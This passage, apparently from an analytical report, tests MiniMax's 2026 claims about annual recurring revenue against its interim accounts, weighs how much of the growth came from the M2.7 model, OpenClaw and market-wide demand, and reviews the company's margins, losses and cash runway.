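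MiniMax does not seem to have published how it calculates ARR. Dolphin Research's notes on the March earnings call give the February ARR without defining it. Caijing's *MiniMax 8 月 ARR 超 8 亿美元，B 端收入占比已升至 80%* (2026), a detailed account of the August call, does not define it either. MiniMax could be annualizing a week or a month, and it could be counting payments or revenue. There is no evidence that it changed its method between February and May, but outsiders cannot rule it out.

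### How much of the revenue is recurring

A subscription continues until the customer cancels it, while API income continues only if the customer keeps sending requests. Suppose two companies each pay MiniMax $1,000 in May. One buys 50 monthly plans at $20 for its programmers, and the other uses the API to translate an archive of old documents. In June, the first company pays $1,000 again, but the second has finished its archive and pays nothing. If MiniMax annualized all its May revenue, each customer would have added $12,000 to ARR.

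API customers can also switch providers fairly easily. Sacra's profile of MiniMax points out that American companies can move between MiniMax, Kimi, DeepSeek and other open-weight models, so a lead on any one benchmark gives a model developer little protection. But API income rises automatically when a customer's software becomes popular, so it can both grow and fall faster than subscription income.

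MiniMax does not report subscription and usage revenue separately. The closest breakdown in its interim results is by timing, with $82.5 million recorded at single points in time and $34.1 million over the period of a service. Companies normally spread subscription revenue over the subscription period and record usage revenue when the usage happens. MiniMax does not list which products belong to each category, but if it follows that practice, subscriptions made up at most 29% of its revenue in the first half of 2026, down from at most 40% a year earlier.

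Customers had also paid for very little in advance. At the end of June, MiniMax held $18.3 million in contract liabilities, which is money customers have paid for services they have not yet received. That equals about 22 days of revenue at the second quarter's rate. The figure excludes any longer contracts that customers had signed but not yet paid for. Still, most of MiniMax's ARR in May was probably an estimate of future spending that customers had not committed to.

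### Dividing the half-year into quarters

The interim results cover January to June as a single period, while the claim of a doubling concerns late March to late May. On the results call, management said that second-quarter revenue was 81.8% higher than first-quarter revenue, according to JRJ's *MiniMax 7月Token消耗量飙至年初20倍 8月ARR冲破8亿美元* (2026). Together with the half-year total, this is enough to calculate both quarters:

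**first quarter = $116.6 million ÷ (1 + 1.818) = $41.4 million**

**second quarter = $116.6 million − $41.4 million = $75.2 million**

Stock Analysis' *MiniMax Group Revenue* gives $25.6 million for the last quarter of 2025. Subtracting that and the first half of 2025 from the year's total leaves $23.0 million for the third quarter. Multiplying each quarter by four makes the figures comparable with ARR:

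| Quarter | Revenue | Annualized | Growth from previous quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–September 2025 | $23.0 million | $92 million | – |
| October–December 2025 | $25.6 million | $102 million | 11% |
| January–March 2026 | $41.4 million | $165 million | 62% |
| April–June 2026 | $75.2 million | $301 million | 82% |

These figures vary in reliability. Ernst & Young audited MiniMax's 2025 accounts but only reviewed those for the first half of 2026. In a review, accountants mainly question management and check that the numbers are consistent, while in an audit they also test the numbers against the underlying records. The 81.8% figure is less reliable than either, because management gave it on the call and it does not appear in the reviewed accounts.

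The first-half total still limits how far off the $301 million figure could be. If revenue had not grown between the first and second quarters, it would have been $58.3 million in each, or $233 million annualized. If first-quarter revenue had been the same as in the last quarter of 2025, second-quarter revenue would have been $91.0 million, or $364 million annualized. Unless revenue fell at some point, the annualized second-quarter figure must be between $233 million and $364 million, and $301 million is near the middle of that range.

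The February ARR also agrees well with the accounts. Management put it above $150 million, and first-quarter revenue was $165 million annualized. February is the middle month of the quarter, so a growing company's February revenue should be close to the quarterly average. This suggests that MiniMax's ARR, however the company calculates it, was close to the revenue it later recorded.

### Testing the doubling

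The reported $300 million is twice the February minimum of $150 million, so $300 million is a lower bound unless ARR fell between February and late March.

Suppose ARR was $150 million on 28 March and doubled every two months until the end of June. It would have reached about $155 million by 1 April. The quarter is three months long, or one and a half doublings, and the average over that time is:

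**average ARR = ARR on 1 April × (2^1.5 − 1) ÷ (1.5 × ln 2)**

The multiplier is 1.76, which gives average annualized recurring revenue of about $273 million, or about $68 million for the second quarter. MiniMax recorded revenue of $75.2 million that quarter, about 10% more, so the accounts fit the claim.

They support the level of ARR better than the speed at which it grew, however. Many different paths lead to the same quarterly total. Each of the following would have produced revenue of $75.2 million:

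| Path of ARR | 28 March | 28 May | 30 June | Growth from March to May |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles every two months through June | $165 million | $330 million | $484 million | 100% |
| Doubles by 28 May, then stays level | $181 million | $362 million | $362 million | 100% |
| Grows at one steady rate from January to June | $215 million | $321 million | $400 million | 49% |

ARR is above $300 million in late May on all three paths, but on the last one it grows by only 49% in two months. That path is also the simplest, because a single growth rate produces the right revenue for both quarters, while the other two require a pause before the doubling.

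The pause could have been ordinary. If ARR rose from about $120 million at the start of January to $181 million in mid-February and stayed there until late March, first-quarter revenue would match the accounts. ARR could then have doubled by late May, as on the second path. The first path is harder to explain because it starts at $165 million, the first-quarter average. If ARR had been growing since January, it would have had to fall to that level before it began to double.

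MiniMax may therefore have doubled its ARR in exactly the two months it named, but only after several weeks of little growth. Sacra reports the May statement slightly differently, saying that ARR had more than doubled from its February level. That claim would be easier to meet, since steady growth would have taken ARR from a little over $150 million in February to $321 million in late May, about three months later. Jiemian's report from the day of the announcement gives the period as two months and is the better source for the wording.

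The accounts do not show ARR for any particular week, so they do not strictly prove that it had reached $300 million by 28 May. An average of $230 million in April and May, followed by $442 million in June, would have produced the same quarterly total. MiniMax released M3 at the start of June, so some extra growth that month is likely, but ARR would have had to nearly double almost immediately. ARR of $300 million or more in late May is much more plausible.

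### Sacra's estimate for April

Sacra, which publishes estimates of technology companies' revenue, put MiniMax's annualized revenue at $400 million by April but gives no source for the number. Sacra treats the company's May statement as consistent with that figure, although doubling $150 million gives only $300 million.

An ARR of $400 million means revenue of $33.3 million a month. If MiniMax had reached that level at the end of April and stayed there, May and June would have brought in $66.7 million. That would leave $8.5 million of the quarter's revenue for April, or $102 million annualized, well below the first-quarter average of $165 million. Revenue would have had to fall sharply in April and then quadruple at the end of the month. If ARR reached $400 million earlier in April, the mismatch would be even larger.

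Sacra might have counted payments that MiniMax had not yet recognized as revenue, such as those for yearly subscriptions. MiniMax's contract liabilities, which include such payments, rose by $10.7 million between December and June. Even if the whole increase came in the second quarter, adding it to that quarter's revenue would give $86.0 million, or $344 million annualized.

A single month or week could still have reached $400 million on this basis. Customers might have bought a lot of credit in April and used it by June, so that it no longer appeared among the contract liabilities. But a brief peak in payments would not mean the business had reached $400 million a year. On the steady path in the table, ARR reaches that level at the end of June.

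### Whether customers paid

A company can record revenue before the money arrives. Customers owed MiniMax $39.1 million at the end of June, up from $10.7 million in December. The accounts give a rough idea of how much cash came in during the half-year:

**cash from customers ≈ revenue − increase in unpaid bills + increase in advance payments**

This gives $116.6 million − $28.4 million + $10.7 million, or about $99 million, which is 85% of the revenue. This ignores sales taxes and written-off debts, which should not change the result much.

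Unpaid bills naturally increase when a company sells more to businesses that pay by invoice. The $39.1 million in unpaid bills equals about 47 days of revenue at the second quarter's rate, and all the invoices were less than a year old. MiniMax also recorded $1.1 million of impairment losses on its financial assets, which include unpaid bills. None of this suggests that much of the revenue was fictitious, though some customers had not yet paid for their spring purchases.

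Sales to a company's own shareholders and suppliers need a separate check, because money the company pays a supplier can come back as sales and make its revenue look larger. Alibaba owns about 11% of MiniMax and sells it cloud computing. According to MiniMax's *Proposed Revision of Existing Annual Caps for Continuing Connected Transactions* (2026), Alibaba bought about $502,000 of API services in the first half of 2026, or 0.7% of MiniMax's enterprise revenue. MiniMax bought $75.6 million of cloud services from Alibaba in the same period, so very little of that money could have come back as revenue. MiniMax has since proposed raising the 2026 limit on API sales to Alibaba from $0.65 million to $7.5 million, so this check will matter more for the second half.

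### The claim of an even split

In her May interview, Yun Yeyi said revenue was about half enterprise and half consumer. The accounts show a large shift toward enterprise services, but by May the shift had probably gone further than she suggested. The figures below for the second half of 2025 are the totals in MiniMax's annual report minus the first-half figures.

| Period | Enterprise services | AI-native products | Enterprise share |
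|---|---|---|---|
| January–June 2025 | $9.2 million | $21.2 million | 30.3% |
| July–December 2025 | $16.8 million | $31.9 million | 34.5% |
| January–June 2026 | $73.9 million | $42.6 million | 63.4% |

Enterprise services became MiniMax's main source of revenue in the first half of 2026, as Caixin's *MiniMax上半年收入1.17亿美元超2025全年 8月ARR达8亿美元* (2026) reported. App revenue rose by 34% from the previous half-year, while enterprise revenue more than quadrupled. Enterprise services accounted for $57.2 million, or 84%, of the $68.0 million increase in MiniMax's revenue.

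MiniMax does not publish the split for each quarter, but the half-year totals make it possible to test what Yun said. If one quarter was evenly split, the other has to make up the difference:

| | Enterprise share, first quarter | Enterprise share, second quarter | App revenue, first quarter | App revenue, second quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| If the second quarter was even | 88% | 50% | $5.0 million | $37.6 million |
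| If the first quarter was even | 50% | 71% | $20.7 million | $22.0 million |

An even split between enterprise and app revenue in the second quarter would imply very strange swings in app revenue. The apps brought in about $15.9 million a quarter in late 2025, so their revenue would have had to fall by more than two thirds over the winter and then rise more than sevenfold in the spring. Yun was speaking approximately, so the enterprise share might have been 55% in the second quarter instead of 50%. Even then, the enterprise share would have been 79% in the first quarter, leaving the apps with only $8.8 million.

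An even split between app and enterprise revenue in the first quarter is much more plausible. App revenue would then rise from about $16 million a quarter to $21 million and level off, while enterprise revenue would grow from $20.7 million to $53.2 million. An even split also fits the later trend, since management put the enterprise share of ARR at about 80% in August. Yun may have been quoting first-quarter figures, as that was the last complete quarter when she gave the interview.

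She could instead have meant the split of ARR in May, but that seems unlikely because MiniMax's ARR would have to be split differently from its recognized revenue, and the two splits were similar a year before the August call. According to Caijing, management said that enterprise customers accounted for about 30% of ARR at that time. Enterprise services made up 30.3% of recognized revenue in the first half of 2025 and 34.5% in the second.

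Yun may also have separated enterprises from consumers differently. The enterprise revenue in the accounts includes individual programmers, and MiniMax attributes part of its growth to "paying individual users" and the Token Plan. If she counted those programmers as consumers, revenue in the first half of 2026 would be evenly split if they had spent $15.6 million. That is about a fifth of what MiniMax recorded under enterprise services, a believable share for a company that sells coding subscriptions from $10 or $20 a month. MiniMax does not publish how much these programmers spent, so it is impossible to tell from the accounts which explanation is right.

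## Did M2.7 cause the growth?

MiniMax says that better models bring in more business. According to Caijing, management said on the August results call that M3 attracted new customers and gave existing ones more uses for the model because it was more capable than the M2 series at the same price. The same argument could apply to M2.7, which cost the same as M2.5 for ordinary input and output and did much better at office work. In a talk at Fudan University's Shanghai Forum, apparently in April, MiniMax vice president Mars Xue (2026) called model intelligence "the only driver of this industry" and argued that each improvement creates demand for work that models could not do before.

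The timing supports MiniMax's explanation. M2.7 came out about ten days before the two months in which the company says ARR doubled, and M3 came out just after them, so M2.7 was its newest language model throughout. But that means anyone who signed up in April or May would probably have started with M2.7, whatever had brought them to MiniMax. Bloomberg's "influx of M2.7 users" could be accurate even if most of those people wanted a cheap model to run an agent and would have settled for M2.5. M2.7's contribution to the growth is the difference between what MiniMax earned and what it would have earned if it had kept selling only M2.5.

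### More customers or more spending

Revenue from selling tokens has three parts:

**revenue = customers × tokens per customer × price per token**

MiniMax publishes growth rates for tokens but no totals, so tokens and price have to be combined into revenue per customer. Enterprise services brought in $15.4 million in the first nine months of 2025, according to the company's draft prospectus, which leaves $10.5 million of the year's total for the last quarter. The figure for the second quarter of 2026, $53.2 million, is an estimate that assumes an even split between apps and enterprise services in the first quarter.

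| | Last quarter of 2025 | Second quarter of 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enterprise revenue, annualized | $42 million | $213 million | 5.0 times |
| Customers | 214,000 (end of December) | 1 million (late May) | 4.7 times |
| Annual revenue per customer | $197 | $213 | 8% higher |

Almost all the growth came from the number of customers. The small rise in revenue per customer could be a small fall, because the number of customers was still climbing. Caixin Global (2026) reported that it passed two million by late August. If it doubled at a steady rate between late May and late August, it was about 1.3 million at the end of June, and revenue per customer was about $165.

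Average spending can stay flat even if older customers use the service more. Suppose the original 214,000 customers had doubled their spending to $394 a year and 786,000 newcomers spent $164 each. The average would again be $213. MiniMax's claim that existing customers found more to do may therefore be true, but the totals aren't enough to confirm it or rule it out.

The same calculation can't be done for the two months in which revenue doubled, because there is no customer count for late March. If the number of customers grew at a steady rate from December to May, it would have risen by 89% in two months. That would nearly double enterprise revenue even if spending per customer didn't change.

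### What MiniMax counts as a customer

In its draft prospectus, MiniMax defines an enterprise or developer customer as a registered account that has made API calls. It asks for little more than an email address or phone number at registration, so it cannot reliably tell companies from individual programmers, which is why it never publishes separate figures for the two.

The prospectus also contains two much smaller counts:

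| Accounts on MiniMax's API platform | Number |
|---|---|
| Had made an API call by 30 September 2025 | 132,000 |
| Made an API call in an average month, January–September 2025 | 16,000 |
| Used at least $50 of API calls in those nine months | 2,500 |

Only 2,500 accounts, fewer than 2% of the total, had used $50 or more. The other 129,500 had each used less than $50, so together they spent at most $6.5 million of the $15.4 million. At least $8.9 million, or 58%, therefore came from the larger users and any custom contracts. Their share was probably much higher, since many accounts would have spent almost nothing.

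MiniMax also reports average spending per paying customer, which it calculates by dividing all enterprise revenue by the number of accounts that used at least $50. The average fell from $27,020 in 2023 to $12,454 in 2024 and $6,167 in the first nine months of 2025, or about $8,200 annualized. The company attributes the decline to smaller customers joining after the first large ones.

In 2025, enterprise revenue averaged about $121 per account across 214,000 accounts. That is consistent with many programmers trying the service and a small number of businesses running real workloads on it. If the proportion of larger users stayed the same, they held about 19,000 of the million accounts in May.

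Revenue per account held roughly steady while the number of customers more than quadrupled. M2.7 could have drawn many people who opened an account and made only a few calls, but they would have added little revenue. MiniMax must also have gained heavy users or sold much more to its existing customers.

### How fast MiniMax was growing before M2.7

Much of the growth had started before the model came out. SemiAnalysis gives 12 February as the date of M2.5's release, which makes the order of events clear:

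| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Early January | The founder of OpenClaw, a popular agent program, begins promoting M2.1 |
| 12 February | MiniMax releases M2.5 |
| February | ARR passes $150 million; daily token use of the M2 series is over six times December's |
| 9 March | MiniMax shares rise nearly 24% on token use linked to OpenClaw |
| 18 March | MiniMax releases M2.7 |
| About 28 March | The two months of the claimed doubling begin |
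| 11 or 12 April | MiniMax publishes M2.7's weights (reports differ by a day) |
| 28 May | MiniMax announces the doubling |
| Start of June | MiniMax releases M3 |

MiniMax reported the sixfold rise in tokens in its annual report, along with a more than tenfold rise in token use under its Coding Plan over the same period. M2.5 was available for only about half of February, so part of the sixfold rise must have come from M2.1 and from new uses for such models.

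New registrations were rising too. Liao's *Inside MiniMax's Global AI Platform Experiment* cites Chinese reports that February's were more than four times December's. MiniMax had added 82,000 customers in the last quarter of 2025, about 27,000 a month. If December was a typical month, a fourfold rise means about 110,000 in February. To reach one million customers by late May, MiniMax had to average about 160,000 a month from the start of the year, so it had probably reached two thirds of that pace before M2.7. The comparison is rough because not everyone who registers goes on to make an API call.

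Token growth through May is harder to measure. According to Caijing, MiniMax's token use in July was 20 times January's, but the company has not published a January figure that links this to the earlier series. If use grew at a steady rate from December to February, January's use was about 2.4 times December's, and July's was about 49 times December's. Use would then have risen eightfold from February to July, or 52% a month, compared with 145% a month from December to February.

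These rates are approximate, since the July figure may include models outside the M2 series. Growth of 52% a month would multiply token use by 2.3 in two months, which fits a doubling of ARR. But use was growing much faster in the two months before M2.7's release than in the months after it. M2.7 may still have had an effect, since growth usually slows as a business gets larger, but the faster growth before its release means that a rapid rise in April and May needs no special explanation.

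Xue also mentioned sixfold growth in usage "over the past two months". He was probably repeating the annual report's figure for December to February, which was also sixfold. If he meant February to April, that would be strong evidence that M2.7 caused the revenue growth.

The accounts are also inconclusive. From them, ARR could have risen steadily from January to June, with no visible effect from M2.7's release, or it could have paused and then doubled from late March, which would favour MiniMax's explanation.

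### M2.7's traffic on OpenRouter

The OpenRouter marketplace publishes weekly token counts for each model, which show how use of M2.5 changed when its successor arrived. *Chinese AI models hit 61% market share on OpenRouter* (Gülen, 2026) reported that M2.5 processed 2.45 trillion tokens in one week of February. Another weekly ranking (OpenRouter, 2026) put it at 2.83 trillion, almost three times the previous week's total.

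| Week | M2.5 | M2.7 | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| After M2.5's launch | 2.45–2.83 trillion | – | 2.45–2.83 trillion |
| Just after M2.7's launch | 1.05 trillion | 1.08 trillion | 2.13 trillion |
| Shortly afterwards | At most 1.04 trillion | 1.32 trillion | At most 2.36 trillion |
| A week in April | 1.05 trillion | 0.96 trillion | 2.01 trillion |

On OpenRouter, M2.7 seems to have replaced some of M2.5's traffic without increasing the total. The first two counts after M2.7's launch come from a copy of OpenRouter's ranking (OpenRouter, 2026) and a later ranking (OpenRouter, 2026). Coinlive reported that in April, M2.7's traffic had fallen 19% in a week and M2.5 was ahead of it again. Together the two models processed fewer tokens than M2.5 alone had in February.

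A new model could still attract a lot of use. Xiaomi's MiMo V2 Pro, which scored one point below M2.7 on Artificial Analysis's index, processed 3.28 trillion tokens in the first of those weeks after M2.7's launch and 4.39 trillion in the later one. The venture capitalist Tomasz Tunguz describes the same pattern over a longer period, in which the lead among open models passed from DeepSeek to MiniMax and Kimi, and later launches by Xiaomi, Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek shifted shares again. M2.5's launch also produced a much larger jump for MiniMax than M2.7's did.

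But OpenRouter covers only a small part of MiniMax's business. At an average price of $0.22 per million tokens, two trillion tokens a week would bring in about $23 million a year, or 8% of an ARR of $300 million. SUFE's *How China overtook the US in AI token usage* puts China's total use at 140 trillion tokens a day, many times OpenRouter's volume.

The marketplace counts probably also miss much of MiniMax's growth in mainland China, where revenue rose from $12.8 million in the second half of 2025 to $45.7 million in the first half of 2026. That rise was nearly half of the company's total increase. The counts above also stop in April, before recurring revenue had finished doubling. They are good evidence that M2.7 was not a breakthrough among developers who switch easily between models, but weaker evidence about customers who buy directly from MiniMax.

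### How M2.7 could still have raised revenue

MiniMax may have earned more from M2.7 than from M2.5 even if total use stayed flat. Thirteen providers sold access to M2.5 in February, while only MiniMax served M2.7 until it published the weights. If MiniMax handled half of M2.5's OpenRouter traffic, it served about 1.2 trillion tokens in the February week. Just after M2.7's launch, it would have served 1.6 trillion, from half of M2.5's traffic and all of M2.7's. That would be a 31% rise for MiniMax while the two models' combined traffic fell. In that case, the closed weights would explain the gain as much as the model's quality.

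This advantage did not last through May. Together AI, Fireworks and other hosts supported M2.7 from the first day of the open release, according to Liao.

M2.7 could also have increased revenue by costing customers more for the same work. Running Artificial Analysis's index cost 41% more with M2.7 than with M2.5. If half of MiniMax's ARR came from text models billed by the token, and half of that traffic moved from M2.5 to M2.7, a 41% higher bill for that work would raise total ARR by about 10%. This could account for a modest part of the doubling if customers accepted the extra cost.

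M2.7 may have mattered most by keeping existing customers from leaving. M2.5 was at least five points behind its closest Chinese rivals on the index in March, so without M2.7, MiniMax could have lost customers to them over the spring. This is probably the best argument for the company's explanation, but MiniMax has published no data for estimating the size of this effect.

### OpenClaw and low prices

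Like other agents, OpenClaw uses a lot of tokens. Xue said connecting it to the most expensive models could lead to a bill of $500 to $1,000 after two or three days. M2.7's input price was about one seventeenth of Claude Opus 4.7's. If the same ratio applied to the whole bill, and both models needed the same number of tokens, the cost would fall to between $30 and $60.

Xue gave this as the main reason for MiniMax's popularity with OpenClaw's users. He said that OpenClaw's founder had used M2.1 while building the program and had promoted the model from early January. KrASIA reported that by early March MiniMax also offered MaxClaw, a version of OpenClaw that ran on MiniMax's servers and came with a basic MiniMax Agent subscription. All of this happened before M2.7, as did the jump in MiniMax's shares on 9 March, which CnTechPost attributed largely to token use linked to OpenClaw.

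MiniMax then presented M2.7 as a better model for OpenClaw. A user might have come to MiniMax because of OpenClaw and stayed because M2.7 completed more of the work. In that case, dividing the revenue between OpenClaw and M2.7 makes little sense, since MiniMax needed both to earn it. OpenClaw is still more likely to have started the growth. 字母榜's *B端暴涨7倍，MiniMax悄悄换了增长引擎* (2026) reports that OpenClaw now has built-in support for MiniMax's models, so it kept bringing in traffic after M3 replaced M2.7.

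M2.7's main prices were no lower than M2.5's, so low prices alone cannot explain why growth sped up in 2026. Low prices mattered because many people had begun using a lot of tokens to run agents and could not afford the leading models. Businesses were also interested. Xue said that Notion, which makes software for notes and documents, had added a MiniMax model to its agent feature after adding models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

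### Subscriptions and video

In its interim results, MiniMax credits the growth in enterprise revenue to more paying users, more API calls and the "rapid adoption" of the Token Plan. Its review of the half-year names M3, which was on sale for only the last month, but does not mention M2.7. This omission is only weak evidence that M2.7 was not the main cause of the growth, because companies tend to promote their current product.

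The Token Plan's contribution was probably limited. According to its prospectus, MiniMax spreads revenue from app subscriptions over the subscription period, so that revenue is part of the $34.1 million it recorded over time in the first half of 2026. App subscriptions made up 58% of app revenue in the first nine months of 2025. If that share held, they accounted for about $24.9 million, which leaves about $9.3 million for the Token Plan, an eighth of enterprise revenue. This assumes that MiniMax records Token Plan revenue the same way as app subscription revenue. If it does, customers who paid for what they used contributed more than the Token Plan did.

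Hailuo AI, MiniMax's video app, also contributed to the growth. It brought in $17.5 million in the first nine months of 2025, almost a third of the company's revenue, and MiniMax named it as a reason for the apps' growth in 2026. But revenue from all the apps rose by only $10.8 million between the second half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, or 16% of the total increase. Hailuo's subscriptions and credits cannot have added more than that unless revenue from other apps fell.

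However, the enterprise figures include some video revenue, because other companies build Hailuo's models into their own creative tools through the API, according to Sacra. So even the growth in API income did not all come from language models, and MiniMax does not divide its enterprise revenue between text, video, speech and music.

### How fast the rest of the market grew

M2.7 would explain less of MiniMax's growth if most sellers of language models were growing at the same rate. OpenRouter's total traffic rose from one trillion tokens a day in February to more than three trillion in May, according to Sacra's *3T+ token/day Coinbase of the inference economy*. At that rate, traffic doubles roughly every two months. A company that kept its share of that traffic would have doubled its token volume in the time MiniMax took to double its ARR.

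This accelerated a longer trend. Codesota's *One year of OpenRouter* (2026) found that total traffic had grown 11.1-fold in the year to mid-April, doubling about every three and a half months. Chinese developers' share of traffic among the leading vendors rose from negligible to more than half.

Revenue grew more slowly than tokens as users moved to cheaper models. Asplund estimates in *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* that OpenRouter's annualized revenue grew 29% a month in the four months to July, or 66% over two months. At that rate, $150 million would become about $250 million. MiniMax reported at least $300 million, so the market's growth would account for about two thirds of the increase, leaving about $50 million for M2.7 and everything else particular to MiniMax. This benchmark is crude because OpenRouter sells many companies' models and earns revenue differently. It could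 also understate M2.7's role if MiniMax needed the new model just to keep up with the market.

DeepSeek grew faster than MiniMax, though from a much smaller base. The Information reported that DeepSeek's revenue in the first seven months of 2026 was $70.7 million, ten times its 2025 total, according to 爱范儿's *MiniMax 违背祖训，企业收入暴涨 700%，偷偷变成了「卖铲子」的* (2026). MiniMax's revenue in the first half of 2026 was 1.5 times its 2025 total.

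Sacra estimates that Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, reached $1 billion in annualized revenue in August and that DeepSeek did so in September. MiniMax had passed $800 million in August. These estimates need some caution, since Sacra's April figure for MiniMax fits poorly with the accounts. They also come after the two months in question. Moonshot reached $1 billion after releasing Kimi K3 in July, which supports the idea that a strong new model can bring in money quickly. The best comparison would use ARR for March and May from Moonshot and Zhipu (also called Z.ai), the developer of GLM-5.

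On the evidence so far, demand for inexpensive agents explains more of MiniMax's growth than M2.7 does. M2.7 probably helped the company win and keep some of that business, but M2.5 would have won much of it anyway.

### Data that would settle the question

Weekly revenue by model would be the most useful addition, if it also covered M2.5. If M2.7's ARR rose by $120 million between late March and late May while M2.5's fell by $70 million, the net increase would be $50 million. A report that gave only M2.7's figure would make its contribution look more than twice as large as it was.

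MiniMax could also group customers by the month they joined and track each group's spending. Suppose the accounts opened in January spent $100,000 in March. If a fifth of them had left by May but the rest had increased their spending by half, the group would spend $120,000. Comparing that 20% rise with the growth in total revenue would separate existing customers' spending from new customers' spending.

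To isolate M2.7's effect, the company would then have to compare accounts that switched to it with similar accounts that stayed on M2.5. The two groups would need to have spent similar amounts before the switch, because the busiest customers may have switched first. If both groups' spending grew at the same rate afterward, M2.7 had little to do with the growth. With records of which program sent each request, the company could make the same comparison among OpenClaw users alone.

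## What the growth cost and whether it lasted

In the first half of 2026, MiniMax spent almost four times as much as it took in from customers. These are the main items in its accounts, in millions of dollars:

| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 30.4 | 116.6 |
| Cost of sales | 26.7 | 95.8 |
| Gross profit | 3.7 | 20.8 |
| Research and development | 124.3 | 296.9 |
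| Selling and distribution | 32.8 | 27.0 |
| Administration | 14.8 | 30.2 |

Cost of sales is what MiniMax spends directly on serving its customers. Gross profit is revenue minus this cost, and it has to pay for everything else. In the first half of 2026, gross profit covered 7% of research and development spending.

Research spending rose by $172.5 million, twice the increase in revenue, which MiniMax attributes mainly to cloud services for training. All 568 employees together cost $68.9 million, including share awards, so at least $228 million of research spending went on things other than staff. MiniMax's accounts don't break down research spending by model, but much of it probably went on M2.7's successors, since M3 came out in June and the video model H3 shortly after the half-year ended. MiniMax spent less on promotion than a year earlier, so increased advertising does not explain its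 growth.

### Why one loss narrowed and the other doubled

MiniMax's reported net loss fell from $402.2 million to $358.0 million, while its adjusted net loss rose from $138.7 million to $293.0 million. Most of the difference between the two measures comes from the preferred shares that investors held before the listing. Because investors could redeem these shares for cash, MiniMax counted them as debt. If the shares rose in value from $100 million to $130 million, the company recorded a $30 million loss, although it had paid out no cash.

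The preferred shares turned into ordinary shares when MiniMax listed on 9 January, so the charge applied to only the first few days of 2026. The adjusted loss leaves it out, along with two smaller items:

| Millions of dollars | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported net loss | 402.2 | 358.0 |
| Change in value of preferred shares | −253.9 | −31.0 |
| Share awards to staff | −6.6 | −28.2 |
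| Listing expenses | −2.9 | −5.7 |
| Adjusted net loss | 138.7 | 293.0 |

The adjusted loss is the better guide to the business, and it more than doubled. It slightly understates the loss because it excludes share awards, which cost the other shareholders something. With those awards included, the loss grew from $145.4 million to $321.2 million. Revenue grew faster, so the adjusted loss per dollar of revenue fell from $4.56 to $2.51.

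### What was left from each sale

MiniMax's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of sales, was 12.1% in the first half of 2025, 25.4% for the whole of that year and 17.9% in the first half of 2026. The full-year figure hides a much better second half:

| Period | Revenue | Gross profit | Gross margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–June 2025 | $30.4 million | $3.7 million | 12.1% |
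| July–December 2025 | $48.6 million | $16.4 million | 33.7% |
| January–June 2026 | $116.6 million | $20.8 million | 17.9% |

Between the last two periods, MiniMax's revenue rose by $68.0 million and its gross profit by only $4.4 million, or about 6.5 cents for each additional dollar of revenue.

MiniMax compares the first half of 2026 only with the first half of 2025, and credits the improvement to more efficient infrastructure. That does not explain why the margin nearly halved after December. 奇点湃's *MiniMax 的中报魔术* (2026), a sceptical analysis of the results, argues that MiniMax grew its enterprise business by charging low prices. Enterprise services used to have a much higher margin than the apps, so their growing share of revenue should have raised the overall margin.

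Low prices are probably part of the explanation, but M2.7's list prices were no lower than M2.5's. More of the traffic may have come from flat-rate subscriptions and cached text, which bring in less per token, or MiniMax may have paid more for computing capacity as demand rose. MiniMax halved M3's price in June, too late to have much effect on a six-month figure, though Wei (2026), in *MiniMax最值钱的东西不在财报里*, partly blames that cut.

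The margin is also relevant to Yun Yeyi's statement in May that M2.7's margin was above the company's 25% average for 2025. Enterprise services had a gross margin of 28% if the apps broke even on their direct costs, or 22% if the apps earned 10%. Yun may have been right, since M2.7 could have had a higher margin than the rest of the enterprise line, but it is unlikely to have been very profitable.

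At a margin of 17.9%, MiniMax spends about 82 cents to provide each dollar of sales. If costs stayed the same, a 10% price cut would reduce the margin to about 9%, and a cut of about 18% would eliminate it. MiniMax therefore has little room to lower token prices unless it also lowers the cost of producing tokens. According to 奇点湃, management expects the margin to improve in the second half of 2026 but not to return to its late-2025 level.

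### How long the money lasts

MiniMax held $1.32 billion in cash and related holdings at the end of June, $272 million more than in December. Its listing raised about HK$5.54 billion ($710 million), according to 奇点湃. That figure is 15% above the sum first reported and probably includes extra shares sold afterwards. MiniMax borrowed another $98 million from banks. Its holdings grew by much less than it raised and borrowed, so it must have used more than $500 million in six months, far more than its adjusted loss.

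Much of the gap came from a $249 million rise in prepayments and similar assets, and from spending on equipment. MiniMax held on to some cash by increasing what it owed suppliers from $57.7 million to $170.1 million.

MiniMax raised HK$16.04 billion (a little over $2 billion) in July, Reuters reported. It sold 35.6 million new shares at HK$268 and issued HK$6.5 billion of bonds that holders can exchange for shares. By late August it had more than $3 billion, according to 信報's *稀宇科技:未來ARR增長續由模型能力提升推動*. At the rate MiniMax spent in the first half of the year, that would last almost three years.

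The bonds could considerably shorten the time MiniMax's cash will last. They fall due in 2027, and holders can convert them into shares at HK$335 each. If the shares are worth less than that, holders will want their money back, and MiniMax will have to repay about $830 million. Its remaining cash would last about two years.

Disney, Universal and Warner sued MiniMax in California in September 2025 over the video app Hailuo AI, and 奇点湃 puts the worst-case damages at $75 million. MiniMax has set nothing aside for its intellectual-property cases, saying it cannot predict how they will end.

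### The summer's growth

MiniMax's ARR passed $800 million in August. Its second-quarter revenue was $301 million annualized, which approximates the rate in mid-May. By that measure, the company grew about 2.7-fold in three months, doubling roughly every two months, the pace it had claimed in the spring.

奇点湃 repeats a suspicion from the business site 虎嗅 that MiniMax calculates annual recurring revenue (ARR) by multiplying one week's revenue by 52 instead of one month's by 12. If revenue doubles every 60 days, the weekly method gives a figure about 14% higher than the monthly one. ARR would then be about $700 million by the monthly method, still more than twice the second quarter's level.

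Enterprise services accounted for about 80% of August ARR, or $640 million. Yicai Global's *MiniMax’s Shares Rise After Chinese AI Firm Narrows Loss, Grows Revenue* (2026) assigns this share to the first half of the year, but Liu's Chinese report makes clear that it refers to current ARR. The remaining $160 million came from consumers, also a large increase from the apps' annualized first-half revenue of $85 million.

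Caijing reported just over two million customers and developers, which puts enterprise ARR at about $320 per customer, up from $213 in the second quarter. Almost all the growth in the spring came from new accounts, but average spending seems to have risen over the summer as well.

MiniMax's income per token probably fell by about half between January and the summer. Annualized enterprise revenue was $42 million in late 2025 and about $83 million in the first quarter, which suggests roughly $60 million in January. It grew about elevenfold from January to August, while token use had already reached 20 times its January level in July.

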